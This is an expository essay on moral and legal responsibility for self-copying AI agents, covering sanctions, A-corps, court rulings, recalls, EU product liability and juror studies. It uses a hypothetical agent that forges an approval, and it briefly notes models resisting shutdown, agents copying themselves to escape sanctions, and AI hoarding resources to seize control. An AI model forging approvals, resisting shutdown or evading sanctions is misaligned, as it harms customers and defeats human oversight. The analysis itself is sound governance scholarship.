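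In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined *fission*, the splitting of one person into two. Surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are not each other. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity matters, rather than identity. Such continuity can connect one person to two successors and can be stronger or weaker. He also thought that a convict might deserve less punishment if little now connected him to the person who committed the crime.

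David Lewis tried to defend the importance of identity in *Survival and Identity* (1976). On his view, when a person splits into two, two people existed all along and shared a single life until the split, like two roads that run together before they fork. If somebody makes 500 copies of instance 4871 after the forgery, then 500 agents were there when it happened, and all of them forged the approval. Lewis softened this result by allowing us to count agents as one while they overlap.

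The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that someone must be identical with a wrongdoer to be responsible for the wrongdoer's act. On his view, responsibility roughly requires that the act be the agent's own, meaning that it comes from the agent's attitudes and commitments. Two successors of a wrongdoer could both own his act in this way, even if neither is identical with him.

All four philosophers therefore give some support to blaming the later copy. It remembers the forgery, continues the mind that committed it and probably still has the attitude behind it. If copying removed blame, a wrongdoer could escape blame by copying itself. But the later copy never had a chance to refuse, because its own run began after the forgery. It might confess to the customer in its first message, and then its conduct would no longer express the attitude we blamed instance 4871 for. I still think blame passes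 to the later copy by default, but what it does next can reduce that blame.

The earlier copy has a good defence, since it was saved before the forgery. The best case against it comes from what philosophers call moral luck. Of two equally reckless drivers, only one may happen to meet a pedestrian, and it can seem unfair to think worse of that driver. We can only guess what the lucky driver would have done if he had met one too, but the retailer can rerun the saved conversation 100 times. If 95 runs end in a forgery, the earlier copy already had the tendency we object to. That justifies a low opinion of the earlier copy, but it still has not forged anything.

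The fresh instance, which has neither the memory nor the conversation, is not responsible for the forgery. Someone could argue from Shoemaker's position that its separate identity is no excuse if the forgery came from the weights, because it has the same weights. But owning an act takes more than having a similar attitude. For example, a man with his twin's violent temper is not responsible for his twin's assault.

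Blaming several copies does not multiply the debt. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who duplicates herself, and suggests that half of her money should probably go to the duplicate. If assets divide that way, debts presumably should too. We might be right to think poorly of each of five hundred later copies, but together they would owe $300, not $150,000.

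### What a sanction could hit

A sanction can deter future wrongs, prevent the wrongdoer from repeating the offense, compensate the victim or express blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds reform, with the sanction as corrective feedback. It also cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities manage shared resources better when they have both mild and severe sanctions. The retailer and the courts can choose among at least six targets for a sanction.

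| Sanction | Deters? | Prevents? | Compensates? | Expresses blame? | Whom it may hit wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the instance | Only if it acts to keep running | Only in that run | No | Weakly | The customer it is serving |
| Revoking credentials | If new ones are costly | Until it gets new ones | No | Yes, if others can see it | Instances that share the credentials |
| Retraining or retiring the weights | Perhaps the developer | If the weights are at fault | No | Unclear | Every other user of the model |
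| Changing the persona | Hardly | If the persona is at fault | No | Weakly | Customers who relied on it |
| Seizing assets | Agents that need the assets | Partly | Yes | Yes | Owners and lenders |
| Fining the company | The company | Indirectly | If victims get the money | Yes | Staff, shareholders and customers |

Ending an instance takes little from it, since an instance of Ava normally ends when the customer closes the window. Schwitzgebel suggests that the death of a duplicated AI person may matter more the further she has diverged from her copies. By that measure, deleting an instance a minute after saving a copy takes only that minute from it. Suspension is no better as a punishment, because a paused instance resumes as if no time had passed. Schwitzgebel asks whether an AI person that runs at a hundredth of human speed should serve a prison sentence a hundred times longer.

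Some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down, so the threat of ending them might influence what they do. But ending one instance deters others only if they know about it. People hear about other people's punishments, whereas a new instance of Ava doesn't know what happened to instance 4871 unless someone puts it in the instructions or the training data.

Retraining changes every later instance, so it is the best preventive measure when the fault is in the weights, but a bad one otherwise. If the retailer's instruction sheet caused the forgery, the retrained model may misread the same sheet. Retiring the model would also take it away from other companies whose instances never forged anything. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. They point out that this reassures a model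 only if it is trying to preserve its weights, rather than its conversation or a group of instances.

Changing the persona can even benefit the wrongdoer. If the retailer renames Ava "Mia" but keeps the same weights and instructions, the only thing it loses is a bad reputation.

It is also doubtful whether any of this is punishment. Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame can give an AI system what it supposedly deserves, because current systems plausibly feel no pain and blame does not obviously frustrate their desires. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that military robots' inability to suffer is a reason not to deploy them, since nobody could justly answer for their crimes. He adds that building robots that could suffer in a way that moved us would defeat the purpose of using them, which is to spare soldiers.

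The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that most good reasons for punishing people, such as deterring, condemning, restoring trust and teaching, do not depend on suffering. A robot could learn from punishment if it had "machine guilt", a state that represents an act as wrong, records how serious it was and changes how the robot judges similar acts in future. Disabling the robot to condemn what it did would then be worthwhile, even if we didn't call it punishment. But the essay concedes that engineers could build a robot that corrects itself as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. A sanction would add nothing to that robot's correction.

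That leaves condemnation, which is still possible after deletion. Altehenger and Menges observe that people still condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Condemning them protests against a wrong, shows solidarity with the victims and helps the living discuss what they owe one another. The retailer's staff can condemn the forgery for the same reasons after instance 4871 is gone, without deleting or fining anything.

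If ending an instance harms it, ending all 10,000 to reach the 200 that made forbidden promises would be collective punishment of the other 9,800. If ending them does no harm, the retailer is doing maintenance and should choose whatever repair works best.

### Escaping a sanction by copying

Human accountability relies on what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls *identity friction*. People can't easily change their faces, fingerprints and relationships, so a penalty tends to stay with the person who received it. An AI agent can copy itself, obtain new credentials and carry on. The paper compares this to a *phoenix company*, which owners set up to continue the same business after abandoning their old company and its debts.

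Suppose that a new credential costs $5 and that an agent typically makes $900 from fraud before anyone revokes it. The agent can then replace a revoked credential in a few seconds for $5. If it must instead leave a deposit that it forfeits on revocation, the deposit has to exceed $900 to make the fraud unprofitable. Requiring a deposit is one way to make revocation a deterrent again. The paper suggests a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that limited the owner's liability. An AI agent's owner would have to register capital or insurance to cover the damage the agent might do.

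When no owner can be found, the paper recommends sanctioning the agent directly, as maritime law does with ships. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could outlive its owner, and a court might then seize its money or "arrest" its software. The comparison with ships is weaker for the software than for the money, because the agent could copy itself to another server before the court acts.

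The paper then describes two ways to handle copies. Under an *individualist* system, each agent has its own persistent identity. A sanctioned agent loses its registration, while similar agents that did no harm continue operating. An agent counts as new if it starts from default settings with no transferred memory and has its own keys. Under a *relational* system, an agent's identity comes from its place in a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations. When it does harm, its supervisors may face extra monitoring, its colleagues may go on probation, and later agents of the same lineage inherit some of its bad reputation.

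The fresh instance of Ava would probably count as new under the individualist system, as long as it had its own key. The later copy would not, because it has instance 4871's memory. That matches the verdicts on blame, but a sanctioned agent could evade the sanction by starting a fresh instance without the memory. The relational system prevents this by applying the lineage's reputation to the fresh instance, which also burdens instances that did nothing wrong. That seems acceptable when the burden is small, as with extra checks, but harder to justify for anything severe.

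Both systems need someone to refuse service to sanctioned agents. The authors want the companies that provide large models to check registrations and sanctions lists, so that an outlawed agent would lose access to the best models. They assume that these companies will cooperate, but an agent running downloaded weights on its owner's computer does not need the companies' services. The authors also worry that agents would pass as human by buying credentials from poor people, and suggest making identities impossible to transfer.

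### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues want to attach sanctions to something that persists while instances are created and deleted. Their *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, is a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Founders must disclose who owns it, and a change of ownership takes effect only when it appears in a public record.

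A public registry would list each A-corp with its owners and the public half of its digital key. The owners give the private half to an AI manager, which can issue limited permissions to other instances. At the retailer, one instance of Ava might have permission to read orders but not to pay anyone, and another might have permission to approve refunds of up to $50. Whenever an instance acts for the A-corp, it presents a certificate, which the bank or customer checks against the registry. A $300 refund from the second instance would fail the check. Websites already prove their identity to browsers in a similar way.

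Any act that carries a valid certificate is the A-corp's act. The A-corp cannot plead that a subagent went beyond its job, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a legal person. Investigators can follow the permissions from the act to the manager's key, and from there to the owners, without deciding whether the later copy is the same agent as instance 4871. If both acted under the same A-corp's certificate, the A-corp pays, and it still exists after both instances have ended.

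The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do. Arbel and colleagues think limited liability would encourage people to use the form, but they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

### Whether an A-corp would behave as one agent

Tying acts to human owners is the easier half of the proposal. Arbel and colleagues also expect each A-corp to develop thick identity, meaning that it will act as one agent with coherent goals. They argue from incentives as follows:

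1. An AI system needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and without computing power it cannot run at all.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and a court can take them if the A-corp breaks the law.
3. A manager that shares control with an AI that has other goals, or that commits crimes, may lose everything it needs.
4. The manager will therefore give wide powers only to instances that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.

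In one example, an instance of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and holds the A-corp's key. Another has instructions to book a flight to Copenhagen and wants a share of control. The first cannot tell whether they are partners or rivals, so it lets the second instance look up taxis to the airport and trusts it more if that goes well. An AI with quite different goals can still work for the A-corp if the manager pays it by letting it spend a little of the A-corp's money on its own projects. People run ordinary companies this way, with trusted founders at the top and employees who work for wages.

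Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, and Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to correct these mistakes. An A-corp whose agents have conflicting goals will waste its money, fail to pay for computing power and stop operating. Over time, the survivors will be those that pursue coherent goals. Outsiders don't have to discover those goals, which removes the main difficulty with defining agents by their goals.

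The argument for coherence is fairly persuasive, but a coherent A-corp may still break the law. Suppose that a fraud would earn an A-corp $4,000, with a 20% chance that a court catches it and takes everything it has. An A-corp that starts with $5,000 and commits the fraud ends up with $9,000 four times out of five, for an average of $7,200. For one that starts with $50,000, fraud would reduce the average to $43,200. Fraud and honesty have the same average result at $16,000, so the threat of seizure deters only A-corps that have more than that. Selection favours A-corps that keep their money, including by fraud, so it would not correct the problem. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would help.

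The incentive is also weaker because a court may take a year to seize anything, while an instance of Ava may exist for ten minutes. The threat works only if some longer-lived manager cares about the A-corp's future and controls what the short-lived instances do. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner who dislikes how the AI managers spend the A-corp's assets could withdraw the assets and close it. An owner who expects a lawsuit would have reason to do the same, and the result would be another phoenix company. Arbel and colleagues think the costs of registering and funding each new A-corp would discourage people from creating them in large numbers, but that depends on how high those costs are.

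Certificates also work best for transactions. In the story of the household network, the agents broke into routers by entering default passwords, which required no certificate. Under the proposal, an act without a certificate does not count as the A-corp's act, so investigators would have to trace it by other means.

### Crime, anthropomorphism and loss of control

According to Arbel and colleagues, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also warns that such businesses could move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that the A-corp is designed to prevent crime, since it publicly links AI actions to known people. A large country could also require such businesses to register before selling to its residents or buying computing power there.

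This is a good answer to the fear of anonymous companies if registration is compulsory. Arbel and colleagues agree that voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian cannot check the credentials of the vehicle that hits her, some agents will lie about who they are, and some of their customers prefer anonymity or would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require certificates from AI agents that take significant actions, and to penalize businesses that fail to check them. Enforcement would then largely determine whether LoPucki's warning comes true, and it is hardest against the criminals LoPucki has in mind.

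Another objection is that the proposal treats software as if it had fears and wishes. Arbel and colleagues answer that only behaviour matters, since a fine can influence any agent that avoids costly options. They offer an online simulation where readers can watch models respond to changing legal penalties. Their reply addresses the philosophical objection but leaves an empirical one, because a model that responds to a fine in a simulation might not respond to the same fine halfway through a real task.

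Critics also fear that A-corps would help AI systems take control from people. An AI might behave well until it had enough money and power to do otherwise, and an A-corp would give it a legal way to accumulate both. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI systems with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for them to do so where courts can see and confiscate those resources. They also argue that an AI that can prosper lawfully has less to gain from rebellion, and that other A-corps that benefit from trade would have reasons to oppose a rebellion. A slower danger is that AI systems come to own much of the economy. In response, they say that governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and that voters could exclude AI from critical sectors.

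These replies work only if governments stay strong enough to seize, tax and exclude. Confiscation also comes after the harm, so it offers little protection against an AI that needs to succeed only once. The A-corp looks more useful for governing large numbers of agents doing ordinary business than for stopping one powerful enough to ignore courts.

### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, compares the bill with their proposal. Under Article 14, an automated company must declare in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its assets for harm its AI agents cause.

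President Javier Milei defended the idea in the *Financial Times*. Days later the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that corporate personhood would give AI access to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and his co-authors side with Milei on the principle. They think AI agents will enter those systems anyway, and that it is better if they do so under registered names and with assets that courts can reach.

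They are less happy with the bill, which they call "a label, not a leash". It makes the company liable but does not require the registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners that would show a victim which company to sue. They advocate a rival design, so they have a reason to stress what the bill lacks, but the gap matters. If 200 instances with no certificates defraud people online, having "Automatizada" in the liable company's name does little to help victims find it. Their answer to Harari is less complete, because a register would show who holds the master key but would not limit what the holder can do with it.

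### Whether the public wants AI itself punished

Lawmakers may have to consider what victims want as well as what works. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public feeling that nobody has dealt with the harm. They review research from several fields and find very little that measures the wish to punish AI directly.

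The most relevant studies are by Lima and colleagues (2020 and 2021). Ungless and colleagues report that participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But most were unwilling to let the systems own assets or have independence, which the researchers considered necessary for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence, and thought it could only reform the system.

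People may not act as they say they would. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra (2004), participants learned that a computer program had given them an unfair share of money. They gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. In a study described in The Gradient, a robot called Robovie refused to admit that players had won a game. Of these players, 65% held it at least partly accountable, whereas none held a vending machine accountable at all. These were minor wrongs, and the machines were much simpler than today's, so the studies are weak evidence of what people would want after a serious crime.

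The philosopher John Danaher predicts that people will not find robots deserving of punishment, and may unfairly punish programmers instead. Lima's results count against the first prediction. Other scholars, like List, fear that companies will blame the AI to avoid responsibility. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch propose naming a person in advance to answer for an AI's crimes. Christina Mulligan objects that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by seeing a substitute punished.

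Copying makes it harder to know what would satisfy people who want an AI punished. Ungless and colleagues ask who "the accused" would be when an AI is distributed or exists in several versions, and whether people would regard deletion as punishment. They cite one study of autonomous vehicles that treated destroying the vehicle as the counterpart of punishing an engineer, and another that found that people do not see switching a robot off as inherently harmful. Researchers could describe the forgery and ask people whether they would be satisfied if the retailer deleted the later copy, retired the weights or dropped the name "Ava". Some might be content with the change of name, even though the next instance would be just as likely to forge an approval.

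## How the law divides liability among developer, deployer and user

A court can usually hold someone liable for a forged approval without deciding whether instance 4871 and its copies are one agent. AI systems are not legal persons, so claimants cannot sue them and instead look for a person or company whose conduct, product or business caused the loss. The number of agents does matter when a court has to classify a defect, compare an AI's conduct with a human's, or decide how many times a company has broken an order.

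### Answering for what a system says

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website.

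The tribunal did not ask whether the conversation, the model or the persona had misled Moffatt. It hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning readily applies to Ava. A customer who let a return deadline pass because Ava had promised her $300 could make the same claim against the retailer.

A German ruling goes further because it protects parties who were not customers. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, heard a complaint from two publishing companies about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When someone typed one publisher's name, Google's software suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting summary on 20 January 2026 stated that the publisher was known for dubious practices. Searches on 26 January and 10 February produced differently worded summaries with similar accusations. The summaries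 had confused the publishers with other firms, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those firms.

The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The publishers did not have to prove that anyone at Google was at fault, and nobody had to work out whether the same "speaker" had written all the summaries. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court answered that people are generally liable for a false statement even if readers could discover the error. Google also argued that its system had since changed and no longer produced the text, but the court still granted an injunction.

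Part of the court's reasoning resembles the worry about responsibility gaps. The owners of the linked websites had never made the accusations, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, as ordinary search engines do, victims of less obvious falsehoods might have nobody to sue.

The judgment dates from 28 May 2026 and became widely known in June. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that it was not final and that Google planned to appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on this position, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In a later case, described in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a court in Aachen barred Google's AI Mode from attributing another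 professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Google had declined to act when the doctor complained.

The Munich order allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If 1,000 people later received the banned accusation, each in a separately generated summary, a court enforcing the order would have to decide whether that was one violation, with a maximum fine of €250,000, or 1,000 violations, with a maximum of €250 million.

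Courts have had to decide before whether related losses count as one insured occurrence or several. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had insurance of about $3.5 billion "per occurrence", and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he argued that two planes meant two occurrences. In 2004 juries found one occurrence for some of the insurers and two for others, depending on which policy wording applied. A retailer that buys insurance for its AI agents should check that its policy specifies whether 200 bad promises from one cause count as one occurrence.

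### Whether a rare bad output is a manufacturing or a design defect

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A soft-drink bottle that explodes because of a crack in the glass has a manufacturing defect, and the next bottle may be fine. If the design makes the glass too thin, every bottle in the line has a design defect.

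Suppose Ava also gives repair advice, and in one conversation in 100,000 it tells a customer to tape down a heater's safety switch. Each time, this causes a fire that does $30,000 of damage, so the expected harm is 30 cents per conversation. If a second program could check every reply for 3 cents and catch 90% of the dangerous ones, it would prevent 27 cents of harm per conversation, and leaving it out looks like a design defect. But if the bad advice appeared only once in 10 million conversations, the same 3-cent check would prevent only about a quarter of a cent of harm. A court might then find the design reasonable, and a family whose kitchen burned would lose its design defect claim. If the family could claim a manufacturing defect instead, it would not have to show that a better design was worth its cost.

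A rare bad output is usually better evidence of a design defect than of a manufacturing defect, if it is evidence of any defect. The family's lawyer could argue that the advice was like the cracked bottle, because nearly all the replies were safe, the developer never intended this one, and it departed from the developer's published standards for the model. But a cracked bottle has a flaw that the other bottles lack, whereas the instance that gave the advice differed from other instances only in its context and in chance, and the design allows both to vary.

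Customers and retailers get access to a system that they know writes a new reply each time. The lawyer's argument would be stronger if each reply were a separate product, because every dangerous reply could then be a faulty unit, and the developer would be liable for nearly all of them, however rare. A manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense would be something like a corrupted copy of the model's weights on one server. Any instance might give bad advice while that server handled it and recover after moving to another.

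### One fault in every vehicle

Companies and regulators have already dealt with software faults that show up in only a few copies. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across two lanes. A driverless Waymo car misjudged where the pickup was going and hit it. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup.

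Two human drivers who hit the same pickup would have made two separate mistakes, but Waymo traced both collisions to the way its software predicted the pickup's movement. It finished updating the fleet a month after the collisions. In February 2024 it filed a recall of 444 vehicles with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Only two had hit the pickup, but the other 442 would probably have hit it too in the same position.

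A larger recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases since the start of the school year, including some after an earlier update that Waymo had expected to solve the problem. A company can correct a shared fault in every vehicle at once, but every vehicle stays dangerous if the correction is inadequate.

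Applied to Ava, this precedent would have the developer correct the model once a few failures reveal a fault in the weights, without waiting for each instance to fail. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion in Singapore, Norhashim also mentions recalls and continued monitoring of AI systems, and observes that developers are often best placed to make changes that affect a whole system.

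Language models are harder to recall than cars. Waymo's cars all do the same job, and Waymo operates them itself. The model behind Ava may also write contracts at a law firm, and retraining could make it worse at that job. The developer also cannot change weights that other companies have downloaded. Finally, a recall determines only who must fix the fault, so people who have already lost money need another basis for a claim.

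### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers software however companies supply it, including over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Victims do not have to prove fault. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so unpredictability is a weak defence.

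According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Until then, the 1985 rules applied, and it was uncertain how far they covered software. A model released in October 2026 would presumably stay under the old rules even if a new instance of it starts in January, because companies place systems on the market, not individual conversations. If the developer retrains the model in the meantime, a court may have to decide whether it has become a new product.

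The basic test is whether a product provides the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a court does not have to classify a defect as one of manufacturing or design. Under the directive's introductory text, once a claimant has proved that one product is defective, a court may also find another from the same production series defective without proof that the second has the same fault. Instances of one model with the same instructions are about as close to a series as products can be. The comparison is weaker when companies give the model different instructions, since the fault may depend on them.

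The developer and the retailer may both be liable. If the model is a defective component of the retailer's service, the developer can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. A retailer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, perhaps by training a downloaded model further, becomes a manufacturer too. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and the company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others.

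Victims normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This would be difficult for a family that received bad advice in a one-in-a-million reply, but the family can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult, the court may accept that a defect was likely.

The directive would not have helped in most of the cases so far. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, such as the retailer's $60,000 and Moffatt's airfare. The burnt kitchen would qualify as damage to property, but the developer could point out that the directive does not count information as a product. The family would then have to argue that the fault was in the software that generated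 the advice. That seems the better view, since a developer can redesign a model to give safer advice, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

### Judging an AI as if it were an employee

Many claims will not concern products. In a *negligence* claim, the claimant has to show that someone who owed her a duty of care acted carelessly and caused damage of a foreseeable kind. The retailer's managers may have been careless to introduce the new instruction sheet without a short trial, whether Ava counts as one agent or 10,000.

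If the managers were careful, a claimant might turn to *vicarious liability*, under which an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Schneier thinks companies should be liable for AI agents as they are for human ones. Otherwise a company that replaced its writers or lawyers with AI would both save their wages and escape liability for the AI's mistakes.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes a legal obstacle to vicarious liability for an AI agent's actions. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, which requires the employee to have a legal duty. Legal duties apply to persons, so an AI agent currently has none to breach.

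One way around this is O'Keefe's *fictive approach*, in which a court asks whether the AI's act would have been unlawful if a human had done it, much as people can discuss whether a king broke the law even if nobody can prosecute him. This requires no change to AI's legal status, and it works well for a single forbidden promise because judges know what to expect of a human refund clerk.

Asking what a human would have done works less well for 200 promises. A clerk who misreads a rule once may have made an excusable slip, but one who repeats the mistake 200 times in a night without rechecking the rule is careless. A court might therefore excuse the mistakes if it imagines 200 clerks, but find serious negligence if it imagines one. No human could hold 10,000 conversations at once, so the human comparison does not settle which of these is right. O'Keefe expects the approach to become more strained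 as AI agents copy themselves, erase their own memories and predict what their copies are thinking.

O'Keefe prefers the *actual approach*, which would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights. Courts could then say that an agent had really committed a wrong, and legislators could write rules that apply only to AI. But somebody would have to specify which entity has the duty, and O'Keefe acknowledges courts may need rules for when several instances count as one actor. The A-corp is one proposal for such an entity. Until legislators choose one, it is probably simpler to handle cases where the comparison with a clerk fails by judging how the retailer tested, limited and monitored its instances.

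Once a court accepts that there was a wrong, vicarious liability can usefully combine an employee's share of the fault with the employer's. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the 60% threshold at which the employer had to answer for the whole loss. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the retailer would be responsible for the full 19% whether a jury assigned it to one Ava or divided it among 200 instances.

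Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still show why a particular defendant is liable. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) draws on remarks by the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to propose a rule that liability follows the instruction. Under this rule, the retailer would be liable for its instruction sheet and a customer for a deliberate jailbreak. The rule is incomplete because it does not cover harm that comes from a fault in the weights rather than from an instruction.

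### Chains of agents from several companies

Following the instruction is harder when one AI agent instructs another. Suppose Ava asks a courier's agent to redirect a parcel of medicine, and the courier's agent asks an address service's agent for the customer's new address. Each agent does something slightly ambiguous, and the medicine goes to the wrong house. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, argues that such chains strain three parts of the law:

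- Product liability: the rules for components assume that a manufacturer chooses the parts of its product in advance. Here an agent chose the address service while it was working, and Ava's developer may never have heard of that service.
- Employer's liability: somebody must have authorised the agent to act. The retailer authorised Ava, but no human approved the particular combination of agents.
- Joint liability: to divide a loss, a court needs to know what each company's agent contributed, and often no one has recorded what the agents told one another.

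Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff and a verifiable identity that connects each agent to its developer. Legislators could also presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. This would give the victim somebody to sue, but it could be unfair to the developer if the coordinating agent gave clear instructions and the address service had bad data.

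The customer may not need such a presumption, because the retailer agreed to deliver her medicine and can answer for failing to do so. The harder problem is how the companies should divide the cost among themselves. If all three agents run on the same developer's model, one weakness in the weights could have produced all three ambiguities. A court that treated the agents as independent products might divide the loss among the retailer, the courier and the address service, and overlook the developer, which could fix the common cause.

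### Where jurors put the blame

In the United States, juries often decide how much fault each party bears, and some jurors may want to blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when people learn that the law does not allow it. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each person two of four stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

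Among the 190 participants who passed an attention check on both stories, 36% blamed the AI in at least one. Participants blamed it more often when the deployer had helped to cause the harm (about 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript) than when the deployer had not (about 10% of answers about the weight-loss plan). People who attributed more agency or feeling to AI systems were hardly more likely to blame them.

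Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or user instead of the deployer. This happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Those 71 include answers that only scaled up the other shares to bring the total back to 100%. The victim or user ended up with more than this scaling would give them in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

Three participants show what is at stake. All had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the victim lost $100,000 and her own share reduces her compensation, their second answers would have these results:

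| Second answer (victim / deployer / user) | Victim is owed | She collects if the user has no money and each defendant pays only its own share | She collects if the deployer must cover the user's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The last column shows *joint and several liability*, as in the EU directive. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. It protects victims when users cannot pay, but it cannot restore what a victim loses when jurors shift the AI's blame to her. In 23 of the 97 answers, jurors shifted that blame to the victim alone.

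One objection to joint liability is that sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay everyone's share of the damages. In the last part of the experiment, participants saw the financial results of their answers. Those who learned about a rule with a sharp threshold moved across the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only about rules without one. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole sum, and cited an assurance about data safety that was not in the story. Such behaviour seems rare, but the participants decided alone and there was no real victim. A jury that has met an injured person may be more tempted.

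The leakage figures have limits too. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without losing the option to blame the AI, so some of the 27% may have changed their minds for other reasons. The term "leakage" also suggests that the deployer should have received all the AI's blame, which is doubtful when the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. The experiment also did not include the developer as a separate party, so it does not show how jurors would divide fault between developer and deployer.

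Nguyen and colleagues connect leakage with what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Running many instances makes it easy to create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the retailer asks one employee to approve all of Ava's 10,000 refund decisions in an eight-hour shift. She has 2.9 seconds for each, so she cannot read them, but she is on record as having approved all 200 forbidden promises. An investigator who asks only who approved the refunds will find her and miss the manager who set the pace.

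### Whether developers should bear more of the liability

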